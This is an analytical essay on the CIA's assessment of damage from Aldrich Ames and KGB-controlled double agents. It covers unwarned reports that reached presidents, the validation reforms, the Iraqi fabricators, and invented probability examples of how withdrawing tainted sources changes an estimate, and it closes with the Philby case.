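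By the spring of 1990, the five people at headquarters who knew about Zhomov's case were voting informally after each exchange with him on whether he was genuine. Only about half of the votes produced a majority in his favor. The CIA settled the question by offering him what he claimed to want. It gave him an altered American passport and arranged for him to travel through Estonia and take a ferry to Helsinki in July 1990. He never arrived. A man on the Leningrad train, possibly Zhomov, handed over a furious note calling the passport too dangerous to use. The new station chief then saw Zhomov in Leningrad, working openly with the surveillance team that was following the chief. The division's leaders concluded that the KGB had controlled Zhomov throughout.

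It is uncertain how much Zhomov delayed the discovery of Ames. Orleans finds no evidence that the CIA ever came to favor Zhomov's explanation over the possibility of a mole, and suggests that the KGB may only have wanted to buy time. The search nearly stopped while Zhomov was active, but the CIA Inspector General blamed the agency's managers, because the officers working on it had turned to work that seemed more urgent between 1988 and 1990. Zhomov may have made the search easier to neglect, but the CIA could apparently have neglected it without his influence.

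The documents remain classified, and many details of the case come from memoirs by participants, including Milton Bearden, who was running the Soviet division when it recommended the passport plan. A Russian memoir by Zhomov's superior contradicts the American accounts on important points. Orleans gives it little weight because nobody else supports its version and its author had his own reasons for telling it.

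The KGB also had a mole inside the CIA, Ames, so it could find out how well its false source, Zhomov, was deceiving the CIA. In 1990 Ames, who did not know that Zhomov was a fraud, warned the KGB about him, and Ames's handler told him not to worry.

### Cuba and East Germany: networks with no honest source

Some CIA officers had doubted Zhomov from his first note. In Cuba and East Germany, the agency failed to notice that the enemy controlled its agents as a group.

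Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected to the CIA in June 1987 and revealed that about four dozen of its Cuban recruits had been working for Havana. Fidel Castro's government was only 28 years old at the time, so the deception cannot have lasted the 40 years reported in the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*. Later in 1987, Cuban state television broadcast a documentary about 27 of the false agents and showed the communications and photographic equipment the CIA had given them. Havana had little left to gain by keeping them secret after Aspillaga's defection.

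The CIA learned about its compromised sources in East Germany after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Markus Wolf, who had run East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s he knew that every CIA agent in the country had either changed sides or worked for him from the start, and that they were all passing "carefully selected information and disinformation". Klaus Eichner and Andreas Dobbert, two former officers of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, made a slightly narrower claim in a 2009 book, writing that the Stasi had detected every CIA operation on East German territory.

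Two senior Americans largely confirmed the retired spies' story, although they had every reason to play it down. Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, said that double agents in Cuba and East Germany had "duped" the agency. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy head, said the fiasco had lasted more than 20 years. Their confirmation matters because retired spies like to boast, and because a service can detect an operation without controlling it.

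Eichner and Dobbert also admitted that the Stasi had tried and failed to place a mole in the CIA. Wolf instead identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, and sent him double agents to recruit. An assessment that begins with what a mole could have known, as the Ames assessment did, would never have covered these sources, because there was no mole.

Judging sources one at a time also fails against such a network. Suppose an assessor gave each of 48 Cuban agents a 30 percent chance of being false and treated the cases as unrelated. He would calculate a chance of less than one in a trillion trillion that all 48 were false, and he would reject the possibility. But the cases were related, because a single Cuban service was behind them. If it could plant or turn one agent without the CIA noticing, it could probably do the same to the next, and once it controlled them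 all, they could confirm each other's stories. An assessor who finds one double agent therefore has to be more suspicious of every other source that the same service could have reached by the same means.

In both countries, the agents' reports had apparently satisfied the CIA for years. The CIA learned that the enemy controlled the agents only after a defection in one country and the collapse of the state in the other.

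### Fischer's charge that the CIA ignored the failure

Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, has made the best-known case that the agency never confronted this problem. He counted nearly 100 false recruits in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union, later Russia, and called them a "massive but largely ignored intelligence failure". According to the Washington Free Beacon, he argued that the CIA dismissed the damage as insignificant and that the congressional committees did not press it to change how it tested sources. He blamed careerism and a dependence on volunteers. CIA officers had so little success in recruiting Soviet agents that they relied on people who approached them, any of whom an enemy service could have sent.

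Fischer knew the subject from working on Soviet affairs at the CIA, but he was also in a dispute with the agency. He sued it in 1996, alleging that it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Ames case. A CIA spokesman declined to comment on his article. According to Fischer, the agency's defence was that the double agents had supplied some good intelligence even while the enemy controlled them.

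That is probably true but a poor defence, because feed material is supposed to be good. Readers can find it useful if they know where it comes from, but the CIA had often not told them.

The CIA seems to have seen the problem but dealt with it slowly and badly, so the claim that it ignored the problem is harder to support. Orleans agrees that the Soviet, East German and Cuban services "badly burned" the agency, but reports that in 1987 it responded to earlier cases by starting to develop a formal review of its sources, the Agent Validation System, which it introduced to its operations directorate in 1991. Fischer could fairly reply that four years is a long time and that the Soviet division was still sending out reports from suspect sources, without warnings, in 1994.

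Some of Fischer's other claims go too far. He wrote that from 1961 to 1989 everything the CIA knew about East Germany was "no more and no less" than Wolf wanted it to know. That could be true only of its agents' reports, since Wolf did not control American satellites or intercepted signals. Fischer also criticised the CIA for first learning from cable television that the Wall was opening in November 1989. No agent could have warned of this, because the East German government had not planned to open it that night. Orleans considers the widely repeated claim that the CIA paid Zhomov $1 million unproven. Nobody has shown that Zhomov received money from the joint CIA and FBI programme on which the estimate is based.

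### The validation reforms of 1995

When Deutch announced his reforms on 31 October 1995, the CIA's formal validation system was already four years old. He promised to revitalise it by involving analysts and counterintelligence officers in cases "from the very beginning". Until then, the officer who recruited a source was often both his main defender and the person who knew him best. An analyst who reads everything on Soviet radars is more likely to notice that a source never adds anything new, and does not depend on that source for promotion.

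Deutch also tried to change what officers were promoted for. The CIA had rewarded them for the number of agents they recruited, which gave them little reason to scrutinize a promising volunteer. He said the quality of recruitments would become the main measure of success. He also set up a Customer Review Process under the National Intelligence Council, which produces estimates for all the intelligence agencies. The process was meant to give readers of sensitive reports more information about the sources without intruding too far into operations.

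These changes addressed real weaknesses, but a deception that fools the officer running a case may also fool the analyst working with him and the customer who receives the intelligence. Involving more people in each case also gives more people the chance to betray it. Ames had sat on the reviews that decided whether Soviet sources were genuine, and a team approach would not have kept him out.

Outsiders can say little about how well the reforms worked, because a service doesn't publish how many of its sources fail validation. The known cases make any system look worse than it is, since double agents whom the CIA catches early usually stay secret, while those who do great harm often become public. Even so, the known cases are discouraging. The New York Times (2004) reported that claims from a defector supplied by an Iraqi exile group had appeared in documents and speeches justifying the invasion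 of Iraq, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified him as a fabricator as early as May 2002. Reports of his claims had not mentioned his link to the exiles, and officials said that leaving it out was "standard practice". The CIA then ordered its operations officers to tell analysts more about their sources' identities and possible motives. More than eight years after Deutch's announcement, analysts evidently still lacked some of the facts they needed to judge a source.

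Another Iraqi source, code-named Curveball, was the main basis for the mistaken American judgement of 2002 about Iraq's biological weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service had not tried to validate him. Because that agency, not the CIA, was responsible for checking him, the failure was not a test of the CIA's new system, but it shows that reforming one agency does little to protect readers who receive reports from several.

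The CIA's worst case came in 2009, when a Jordanian it believed was its own recruit blew himself up at a camp in Afghanistan and killed seven of its officers and contractors. Fourteen years after the reforms, a double agent could still get close enough to his handlers to kill them, though a single attack can't show how often validation fails.

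## Finding and correcting the reports already sent out

Once the Damage Assessment Team had decided which sources to doubt, it had to find their reports and learn which ones had mattered. No single office knew both. The CIA's Soviet division could say who had supplied a report but rarely how readers had used it. A Pentagon official might remember a report that had changed a weapons plan but would not know who had supplied it.

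### Asking the readers what had mattered

On 12 January 1995 Teresa Roberts, a member of the team, met officers from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, and from Army, Navy and Air Force intelligence. According to her record of the discussion, the CIA's *Meeting on Support to the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995), Haver wanted each organisation to list the "Blue Border" reports and sensitive memoranda that had a major impact on it. Blue Border reports were specially restricted, so few people would have read any one of them.

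The request covered the Soviet Union, Russia and Eastern Europe from January 1985 to February 1994, which included all of Ames's time as a spy. Roberts explained that the team wanted only the reports that had affected programmes, policies or doctrine, not every report the military had used. She suggested looking at major purchases and policy decisions.

The DIA and the services had already listed the reports they had received, and specialists were going through them to pick out the important ones. Someone at the meeting pointed out that reports were sometimes hard to recognise by their titles. After some discussion the group decided to carry on as planned, but the difficulty was real. An officer who saw a title like "Soviet air defence developments" in 1995 might have had to remember which of several similar reports had worried him in 1988, and many of the people who had read them then would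 have changed jobs.

Asking readers only for the important reports saved the team from tracing the effects of all the others, but it made the search depend on memory. People tend to remember reports that surprised them and might forget one that confirmed what their office already believed, even if the office had stopped looking for other evidence because of it. Some readers had also used a report to justify a purchase, which gave them a reason not to mention it.

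The services were to send their lists to the DIA, which would forward them "untouched" to a contact in the CIA's Central Eurasian Division, the successor to the Soviet division that had issued the reports. This was practical because the division held the files that linked each report to its source. It also meant that officers whose own work was under review would learn which reports the readers considered important.

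Meanwhile, the team was to read the case files and other reports from the sources Ames had compromised, and try to determine whether anyone had "adulterated" the information these sources sent after he betrayed them. It would then go back to the readers to ask what effect the doubtful reports had had. Roberts expected a draft of the whole assessment by 1 May 1995. Deutch presented the finished version to Congress on 31 October.

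### The 95 reports without a proper warning

The team identified some 900 reports from 1985 to 1994 and found that many came from sources under Soviet or Russian control. Risen explained that the rules allowed CIA officers to send out information from a double agent if the report clearly stated that the source was questionable or controlled. Some of the reports carried such a warning, but 95 broke the rules because they lacked a proper one. Of these, 35 came from sources the CIA believed were controlled and 60 from sources it only suspected were controlled.

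The 95 reports are about a tenth of the 900, but that fraction is a poor guide to the CIA's Soviet reporting as a whole. The 900 reports, which span nine years, look more like a selection of important ones than a full count, and they probably came at least partly from the readers' lists. Senators Arlen Specter and Bob Kerrey, the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, objected that the team had not reviewed every report from suspect sources and had left the State Department out of its study. The true number of reports without a proper warning could therefore be higher than 95.

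The 95 reports are those whose readers were not properly warned that the KGB might have supplied them, whether or not the information was accurate. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many reports were false.

### How many reached a president

Specter announced on 9 November 1995 that 11 of the reports had gone to presidents without proper disclosure. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said most went to Ronald Reagan and George Bush, and at least one to Bill Clinton just before he took office in January 1993. In December, Deutch said that "at least three" of the 95 had appeared in reports to the president, one from a source the CIA believed was controlled and two from sources it only suspected were controlled.

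The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since "at least three" is a minimum. They still differ widely, because Specter's 11 all came from the 35 reports whose sources the CIA believed were controlled, and Deutch mentioned only one of those reports.

Deutch and Specter were most likely counting different things. Deutch seems to have counted reports whose contents appeared in papers written for the president, while Specter may have counted every report sent to the president, whether or not anyone used it. The figures were also still changing in November. On the day Specter gave his total, he raised the number of cases involving one CIA officer from 16 to 27. Deutch spoke a month later and had more time to check, but his agency was reluctant to publish the details, so his figure is not necessarily better.

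At least three reports, and perhaps as many as 11, reached a president without a proper warning. Both figures are far smaller than the first news stories implied. The Michigan Daily's *CIA report* (1995), reprinted from the Los Angeles Times, referred to "much of the information the President was reading" in top-secret reports. Eleven reports between 1986 and 1994 would be little more than one a year. But a president could also learn of a suspect source's claims from a finished estimate that used them without identifying the source, and it is unclear whether either man's figure includes such cases.

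### Why the warnings were missing

A warning could easily disappear because readers knew a source only from the reports officer's description. Reports officers often saw a source's material first and sometimes knew more about him than the officer who met him. The division's chief approved their reports before analysts elsewhere saw them.

Intelligence officials told the Los Angeles Times that a handful of reports officers in the Soviet division were mostly to blame. They attributed most of the cases to Robert Lubbehusen, the division's retired chief reports officer. He was the unnamed officer whose total Specter raised to 27. If all 27 reports were among the 35 from controlled sources, he was responsible for more than three-quarters of those. His successors also left out the warnings, so the practice did not depend on him.

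These officers do not seem to have meant to deceive anyone. They thought they had screened out the KGB's false items and that the rest was genuine and valuable. They believed a warning would only distract readers from it.

An invented example shows why screening protected them less than they supposed. Suppose a controlled source delivers 100 items, and the CIA can check 70 of them against satellite photographs or other evidence. The KGB includes ten false items but puts only two among the 70, because it has a good idea of what satellites can see. A careful reports officer finds and removes those two. About 92 percent of the 98 items he sends out are true, but eight of the 30 items that nobody can check, more than a quarter, are false. Those 30 are the items for which a service most needs a human source.

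The Pentagon's weapons developers and buyers added to the pressure by constantly asking for raw intelligence on the Soviet military as quickly as possible. After the losses of 1985 and 1986, the division had few untainted sources who could provide it. Richard Kerr, the CIA's deputy director in 1991, recalled a debate inside the agency over whether some Soviet military documents from 1988 were authentic. The documents had come from suspected double agents, and the CIA sent them to the Pentagon anyway.

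Members of Congress accused the CIA of omitting warnings to protect its dubious sources. That motive was understandable, because if Moscow learned that a report labelled its source as KGB-controlled, it would know that the CIA had seen through him. Because Ames was still at work, that danger was greater than anyone realised. But the CIA's rules required the label, and the agency could limit the risk by sending such a report to very few people, or to nobody.

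The Los Angeles Times' *The CIA*, an opinion article from November 1995, suggested a less respectable reason, that the CIA kept sending the reports to hide the loss of the agents. A division that suddenly had nothing to send from Moscow would have had to explain why. However, Specter said that mid-level officers had decided to keep sending the reports, and their superiors had more to lose if the CIA admitted that its Soviet operations had collapsed.

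### The officers' defence

Some CIA officials denied the charge outright and said the reports had identified the doubtful sources properly. Specter's account partly supports them. He said reports sent to other agencies had indicated that the sources were questionable, but the presidents were not told. If he was right, the CIA had enough doubt to warn other agencies, which makes its failure to warn the presidents harder to excuse.

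Combest and one of Lubbehusen's defenders both said that some of the intelligence in the reports may have been genuine. That may well be right, but nobody at the CIA could be sure when the reports went out, and a reader who knew about the doubt could have looked for other evidence.

Deutch had asked Hitz, the inspector general, for a special report on the missing warnings, and the report confirmed the team's finding. Hitz recommended holding 12 people responsible. The Michigan Daily listed three former heads of the CIA among them: William Webster, Robert Gates and Woolsey, who had commissioned the damage assessment. The three men protested that they couldn't have known that the Soviets controlled the sources, but Kerrey thought they should have known. The three also complained that Hitz had examined the Soviet division in 1991 without pointing out the problem.

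Deutch decided to punish only those who had played a direct part and had the opportunity or responsibility to act, a standard that spared his three predecessors. Eleven of the 12 officers had already retired, so he could impose few penalties. In his October statement, Deutch said he had reprimanded the one officer still employed, reprimanded or warned four others, and barred two more from working for the CIA again. He would have dismissed those two if they had not already left, and he would have taken no action against the remaining five. His standard was fair to a director who could not check the source of every report, but lenient toward managers who had never asked about sources.

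### A warning that failed to reach its readers

Deutch also passed the damage assessment to other agencies so they could limit the harm. By then some of the reports were almost ten years old, and a correction helps only if the next person who opens the report sees it. A correction can fail even when the original report is only a few months old, as happened with an Iraqi defector whom the DIA identified as a fabricator in 2002.

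The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, had brought the defector, a major, to the DIA. He invented information but was not a double agent, because no enemy service was choosing what he said.

The DIA first questioned him in February 2002. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile biological weapons laboratories to evade inspectors. According to *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019), the DIA soon had suspicions about him but kept up contact because he had passed a polygraph test. It broke off contact in March, after he took part in a media event organised by the exile group, against the DIA's instructions. In May it issued a "fabrication notice", a message telling readers that a source is unreliable. A foreign intelligence service that had interviewed him the previous December helped persuade the DIA to issue it.

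The DIA had therefore recognised the problem within three months and warned its readers, which was much better than the CIA had done with its Soviet sources. Yet analysts began using his claims in finished intelligence again in July. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war*, another intelligence assessment questioned his credibility that month. His claims still appeared in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint judgement on Iraq's weapons, and President George W. Bush cited them in his State of the Union address in January 2003.

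The mistake was largely clerical. The DIA's human intelligence service had sent readers a notice warning them about the man, but it had not recalled his report, which would have withdrawn it from use, or attached the notice to it electronically. An analyst who found the report in a database that summer would have seen nothing wrong with it unless he remembered the notice and realised that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious from the report itself. The military readers of 1995 had similar difficulty recognising old reports by their titles.

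Even someone who knew about the notice could fail to recognize the major's information. On 2 and 3 February 2003, a division chief from the DIA's human intelligence service attended meetings where officials checked a speech that Secretary of State Colin Powell was about to give to the United Nations. The division chief knew that the agency had declared the major a fabricator, but he later said he had not been aware that some of the information under discussion came from the major. Nobody had told Powell about the notice, and he used the information in his speech on 5 February.

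The major's report appeared to confirm Curveball's story about mobile laboratories, but it probably made little difference to the estimate. Curveball was the main source for the claim and had supplied about 100 reports, while the major had supplied one. A Senate committee nevertheless found that the agencies' use of the major's information had "constituted a serious error", according to *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*, a September 2006 New York Times article. Five Republicans on the committee filed a dissent that played down the exile group's influence.

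Agencies can also be slow to issue a correction. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts investigating in Iraq had concluded that Curveball's reports were "all false". Some of their colleagues still believed him, and senior managers did not want to disown him in case he proved right. The CIA recalled his reports only in May 2004, after its officers had questioned him in person. Another source for the mobile laboratories took back his story in October 2003, but by March 2005 the DIA's human intelligence service had neither recalled nor corrected his report.

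After these failures, that service began reissuing a fabricator's reports with the notice or recall attached. The head of the CIA also started work on a system to link reports with later corrections across all the agencies. But in March 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to track which sources a finished paper had used, so an analyst who learned that a report was false could not simply look up the papers that relied on it.

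## Tracing doubtful reports into estimates, weapons programmes and negotiations

Even with a perfect index of the reports behind every paper, the Damage Assessment Team would have known only which reports an analyst had used, not how much each had influenced him. An analyst who judges that a new Soviet fighter will enter service in 1992 may cite a dozen reports. He doesn't record that one accounts for half his confidence and another for none, and he may not know. The official who reads his paper then considers it alongside a budget, the demands of rival services and his existing views of the Soviet Union, and he doesn't record how much each influenced him either.

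The team therefore had to rely on the readers it was already questioning. The CIA record of the January 1995 meeting shows that the DIA and the military services would also be able to comment on the damage assessment before it became final. This was sensible because only they knew how they had reached their decisions, but it also gave organisations that might have bought the wrong weapons influence over its findings about those weapons.

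### What Deutch reported in December 1995

Deutch published the team's main findings on policy and weapons in December 1995, after what Risen called a "behind-the-scenes tussle" between the CIA and the Senate over how much to release. Risen thought Deutch was trying neither to endorse nor to dismiss Specter's charges, so Deutch's wording probably reflects some bargaining.

According to Deutch, the team concluded that Moscow had used its controlled sources to persuade Washington that the Soviet Union was still a superpower with strong military research. He gave three examples of their influence on American analysis. One was a late-1980s report on American general purpose forces, which are conventional forces such as army divisions, warships and tactical aircraft. The sources had also influenced analyses that changed plans for supplies and bases across a whole theatre of war. Their reports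 may also have led analysts to exaggerate Soviet and Russian research on cruise missiles and fighter aircraft.

The team had separately reviewed decisions to buy weapons. Deutch said that the effect ranged across programmes from "negligible" to "measurable, but only on the margin". He denied that the controlled reports had determined policy. Yet he also told Congress that they had "a substantial role in shaping the debate", according to *Rethinking Intelligence* in Government Executive, a magazine for federal managers. These statements are hard to reconcile completely, because most people would call changing where an army keeps its supplies a decision. Perhaps Deutch meant that the reports had altered details of plans and purchases without changing which ones went ahead.

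The 35 reports from sources the CIA believed were controlled dealt with weapons technology and arms control, and Ames had given Moscow American intelligence papers prepared for negotiations on long-range nuclear weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. The team nevertheless found "no major instance" in which the Soviets had manoeuvred American or NATO negotiators into giving up a military capability, or into accepting inspection terms they would otherwise have refused.

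This is probably the most reliable of the findings, because a treaty is easier to check than an estimate. Its terms are in writing, and an assessor can ask why the American side agreed to each one. But the finding covers only concessions the United States made. If Soviet negotiators had read in the stolen papers what American intelligence could and couldn't verify, they might have refused terms they would otherwise have conceded. The American files would then show an ordinary Soviet refusal, and nobody could tell from them that the papers had influenced it.

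### How true reports could still mislead

Combest's view that the controlled sources had passed genuine information and Deutch's account of an exaggerated Soviet threat could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Suppose the Soviet Union has ten missile and aircraft projects, and seven have stalled for lack of money. The KGB lets its controlled sources report truthfully, but only on the other three. Every report that reaches Washington is accurate, but analysts see only healthy projects and conclude that Soviet military research is flourishing.

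Before 1985 a genuine source might have told the CIA about the seven that had stalled, but Ames had betrayed many of the people who could have done so. In December Deutch said that the losses had made it harder to see how far Soviet and Russian military technology had declined. The controlled sources had reason to conceal that decline. An assessor can in principle trace a report into an estimate, but can't trace the reports that sources would have sent if they had lived.

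The same difficulty affects what Deutch said about politics. He told Congress that Ames's spying had left the United States less able to understand relations between the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and the Communist hard-liners in the late 1980s, and less able to predict what Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, would do about nuclear proliferation and the other former Soviet republics. Thomas Powers, who has written a book about the CIA, went further in the Los Angeles Times. He thought the KGB was unlikely to have exaggerated Soviet strength, because the American military build-up was helping to bankrupt the Soviet Union. He suggested that the KGB might instead have used its controlled agents to undermine Gorbachev, which would help explain why the CIA was slow to see that he was a real reformer.

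Powers was right that the exaggeration did Moscow no obvious good, but intelligence services do run operations that harm their own countries. Unlike him, the team had studied the reports, and he cited none that misrepresented Gorbachev. The loss of the genuine sources would explain the CIA's slowness about as well as a plot would.

### From "billions of dollars" to $200 million

Specter made the largest claim at the end of October, saying that the controlled reports might have cost "billions of dollars" in needless weapons. Members of Congress mentioned the F-22 fighter programme, which cost many billions. They also described a case in which doubtful sources supplied documents about a new capability in a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, and the United States then spent heavily on aircraft radar. By 9 November, Specter and Kerrey were saying only that Congress was still trying to determine the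 effect, though Specter wouldn't concede that his first figure might have been too high. In December he quoted a Defense Department official who put the cost of speeded-up purchases at about $200 million.

That is at most a tenth of "billions", and it measures the cost of buying equipment sooner when the Pentagon might well have bought it later, whereas Specter originally accused the Pentagon of buying weapons it did not need at all. The smaller figure fits Deutch's phrase "on the margin" much better, but it reached the public second-hand, and it isn't clear how the official calculated it.

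The team does not seem to have endorsed the larger figure. The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *Spies' Lies* attributed an estimate of billions to the CIA's own report and named the F-22 and the Seawolf submarine as examples. But people who had read the classified assessment told the Los Angeles Times that it suggested the controlled information had "influenced" some purchases, and that it carefully avoided calling the information decisive. Their account is more credible because it matches Deutch's statement a month later.

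The case of the F-22 was also weaker than it first sounded. Development began in the early 1980s, before Ames started spying, and an official who had worked on the aircraft said that its designers had relied on specific, unchallenged knowledge of Soviet fighters. The Pentagon reduced the F-22's capability when it went into full development, which officials frightened into overspending by the KGB would be unlikely to do. The KGB can't have caused the wider Reagan build-up either, because the defence budget roughly doubled between 1980 and 1985 and then levelled off, and Ames first approached the KGB only in April 1985.

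These dates show that controlled reports did not launch the F-22, but the reports may have affected later decisions in the 20-year programme about how many aircraft to buy, how fast, and with which equipment. Without the reports, the Pentagon might have cut the aircraft's capability further. The budget figures don't rule out an effect either, since spending that levelled off after 1985 might otherwise have fallen.

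Donald Yockey, a former head of weapons buying at the Pentagon, offered another defence, saying he had paid more attention to military intelligence than to CIA reports. But the two were not separate, because the DIA and the services' intelligence branches were receiving the CIA's restricted reports. Air Force analysts could have passed a controlled source's claim on to Yockey in a paper of their own, without his ever reading a CIA report.

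### The Pentagon's review

The Defense Department (1995) told reporters on 2 November that it was examining how the reports might have affected its purchases, policies and operations. The CIA had first told it of the problem early that year. Its deputy spokesman, Captain Mike Doubleday, said it was too soon to know whether the United States had spent too much or too little as a result. Hardly anyone else in the public argument considered that it might have spent too little, although an enemy can use a false source to hide a weapon as well as to invent one.

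Doubleday said the review covered the past four or five years. If he meant that literally, it would have started in about 1990 and missed the late 1980s, when controlled sources influenced the analysis of general purpose forces that Deutch singled out. He may have been speaking loosely, since he also referred to decisions made under Reagan, who left office in January 1989.

Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, the director of the DIA, led the review panel. By 17 November, the panel had found no policy or purchase that the doubtful reports alone had shaped. Lieutenant General James Clapper, who had recently led the DIA, told the House Intelligence Committee that the reports had affected no policy or weapons decision, and Haver agreed. Preliminary studies by the State and Defense Departments concluded that the reports had played no significant role in any decision about policy, doctrine or budgets.

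The officials closest to the decisions all gave similar answers, and they knew far more about weapons buying than the senators did. But the DIA was assessing reports that it had received and passed on itself, and the panel reached its early conclusion about two weeks after the department announced the review.

Their claims also differed. A report can play a significant part in a decision without being the only reason for it, so the panel's finding was weaker than the one in the preliminary studies. Combest's statement that there was no evidence that any single decision "came as a result of" the reports was somewhere between the two in strength. Haver agreed that the reports had affected no decision, but his own team had found measurable effects on some programmes, so he presumably meant that the reports had not changed whether the Pentagon bought a weapon.

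Doubleday had given a general reason to expect the panel's result, saying that American officials never base a decision "solely" on one report because they draw on hundreds or thousands of sources. Combest and several intelligence officials similarly argued that weapons buying was too slow and complicated for a trickle of Soviet information to make much difference. These arguments are a fair reply to the claim that one forged document produced a fighter aircraft. Whether they also show that the reports had little effect depends on how the other sources were related to the doubtful ones.

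### Withdrawing one report out of five

An invented estimate shows how much this can matter. Suppose American analysts are asking whether the Soviet Union will deploy a new cruise missile within three years. Before seeing any evidence they think there is a 10 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then receive five pieces of evidence:

- an agent in Moscow says the missile is nearly ready, that its designers call it "Product 80", and that a factory in the Urals will build it;
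- a defector describes working on its engine;
- a ship's radar tracks a test flight;
- an intercepted telephone call concerns the missile;
- a satellite photograph concerns the factory.

Suppose each of the five pieces of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if the missile is coming as if it isn't. If all five are independent, together they multiply the odds by 243, from 9 to 1 against to 27 to 1 in favour. The analysts are now about 96 percent sure, so the Navy, which had decided to buy a new defence if the probability passed 75 percent, buys it.

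Years later an assessor learns that the KGB controlled the agent and would have sent the same story whether or not the missile existed, so he withdraws the agent's report.

In the first version of the example, the other four pieces of evidence do not depend on the agent's report. The men on the telephone plainly discuss a new cruise missile, and the photograph shows one on a trailer outside the factory. Withdrawing the report divides the odds by three, to 9 to 1. The analysts should have been 90 percent sure instead of 96, and the Navy would still have bought its defence.

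In the second version, the men on the telephone mention only a delay to "Product 80", and the photograph shows only a large new building. The agent had told the analysts what the name meant and what the factory would make, so they took the call to be about a missile and the building to be an assembly hall. Without him, the call could be about a tractor and the building could be a warehouse, so neither counts for or against the missile. Only the defector and the test flight remain, and they raise the odds from 1-to-9 to even. The probability is therefore 50 percent rather than 96, and the Navy would not have bought the defence.

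The real loss will often lie between these two. Even someone who had never heard of the agent might have thought the building looked slightly more like an assembly hall than a warehouse. If the call and the photograph each keep half their original multiplier, each is one and a half times as likely if the missile is coming as if it is not. The probability then falls to about 69 percent, which is still too low for the Navy.

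The estimate could reach the same conclusion and cite the same five items in both versions. In either one, an official could truthfully say that the purchase had not rested on the agent's report alone, although in the second the Navy would not have made the purchase if the agent had never reported. The Pentagon panel's finding is therefore compatible with either a large effect or none.

An assessor can also go wrong by withdrawing doubtful reports one at a time. If, in the first version, the KGB had also controlled the defector and staged the telephone call, withdrawing any one of the three reports would still leave the probability at 90 percent. A reviewer who tested them separately would therefore conclude each time that the judgement still held. Withdrawing all three together would lower the probability to 50 percent. Haver's team therefore needed to remove every doubtful report on a subject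 at once, including those that had carried a warning, before asking what was left.

The Pentagon's defenders could have used the same arithmetic to make a better argument. If the analysts had given the missile a 50 percent chance from the start, the defector and the test flight alone would have made them 90 percent sure, even in the second version, and the agent would have made no difference to the purchase. This may describe the real Pentagon fairly well. Its officials may not have needed the KGB to persuade them that Moscow would spend whatever it took to keep a dominant military position. That was the regular conclusion of *Soviet Military Power*, a booklet that the Pentagon published annually throughout the 1980s and that Government Executive described as "hype".

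### What it means to shape a debate

Deutch's remark about the debate points to an effect that even the better test could miss. Suppose officials argue for a year over whether to buy 400 or 600 fighters, all assuming that a new Soviet aircraft will be flying by 1992, and choose 400 because of the budget. If a controlled source supplied that date, he is the reason nobody proposed 200. But a reviewer who reads the minutes will find a decision about money, with no mention of any Soviet source.

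An assumption of this kind can outlast the report it came from. Once a programme requires an aircraft to defeat a certain missile, engineers may design to that requirement for years without checking who reported the missile. Combest's side argued that the length and complexity of weapons programmes protect them against false information, but these also make false information harder to remove once a programme has adopted it.

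To look for such effects, an assessor would have to give the remaining evidence to analysts who had never seen the doubtful reports, ask them what they would have concluded at the time, and compare their answer with the assumptions in the planning papers. By 1995 this would have been difficult to do fairly, because everyone knew that the Soviet Union had collapsed. An analyst who knows that will find its weapons programmes less impressive than he would have in 1988, whatever he reads. The method also works only if the original analysts were honest and only their sources were false, which an assessor can't assume when the spy wrote the judgement himself.

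## When the spy helped to form the judgements: Philby and Ana Montes

Kim Philby and Ana Montes both held jobs that let them shape their services' conclusions, so they could help the enemy without passing on a single false report. Philby decided which leads about Soviet spying his section would pursue, and Montes advised Pentagon officials in her papers on what to think of Cuba. An assessor of the Ames case could at least try to withdraw the doubtful reports and see what was left, but doing so helps much less when the spy also decided which reports mattered.

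### The posts that gave Philby his influence

Philby first had this kind of influence as head of the anti-Soviet section of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). The head of such a section sees tips about Soviet espionage from stations abroad, decides how much effort each one deserves, and advises his superiors on whether an informant is genuine. If he notes that an informant seems vague and probably wants money, they may drop the case. An assessor who reads the note years later will see a sensible remark by an experienced officer, and will have trouble telling whether it was a deliberate deception or an honest mistake.

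Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, distinguishes Philby from Ames and Hanssen because Philby worked so close to the point where information turns into judgement. He could see what his service suspected, what its allies believed and which doubts were emerging.

In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Turkey, privately offered to defect to Britain and identify Soviet agents in London. MI6 gave the case to Philby, who told the Russians. According to The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*, Soviet agents seized Volkov and his wife and executed them in the Lubyanka prison in Moscow. An assessor could work out fairly easily what had gone wrong, but not what Britain had lost. Volkov left no reports to correct, and no file can show how differently British officers would have read the next few years of evidence about Soviet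 spying if they had known the names he was offering.

As MI6's liaison officer in Washington, Philby also explained British views to the CIA and the FBI. A liaison officer can present his own opinion to one ally as the considered view of the other. Officials who hear the same view from London and Washington are likely to assume that each reached it independently.

### Interrogations without an assessment

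Philby came under suspicion in 1951, after Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, two other British officials who spied for Moscow, disappeared. In January 2025 the National Archives opened 21 files on him from MI5, Britain's domestic security service. They include transcripts of his 1951 interviews with Dick White, MI5's head of counterintelligence, in which Philby tried to blame Burgess for warning Maclean. On 12 December that year Helenus Milmo, a barrister and MI5 officer, questioned him far more aggressively. In the 89-page transcript, Philby often has no answer, but he does not confess.

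White and Milmo were trying to find out whether Philby was a spy. While that was in doubt, MI6 had no agreed reason to disown the opinions he had written, though a cautious service could have started re-reading them anyway. Nobody outside MI6 knows whether it did.

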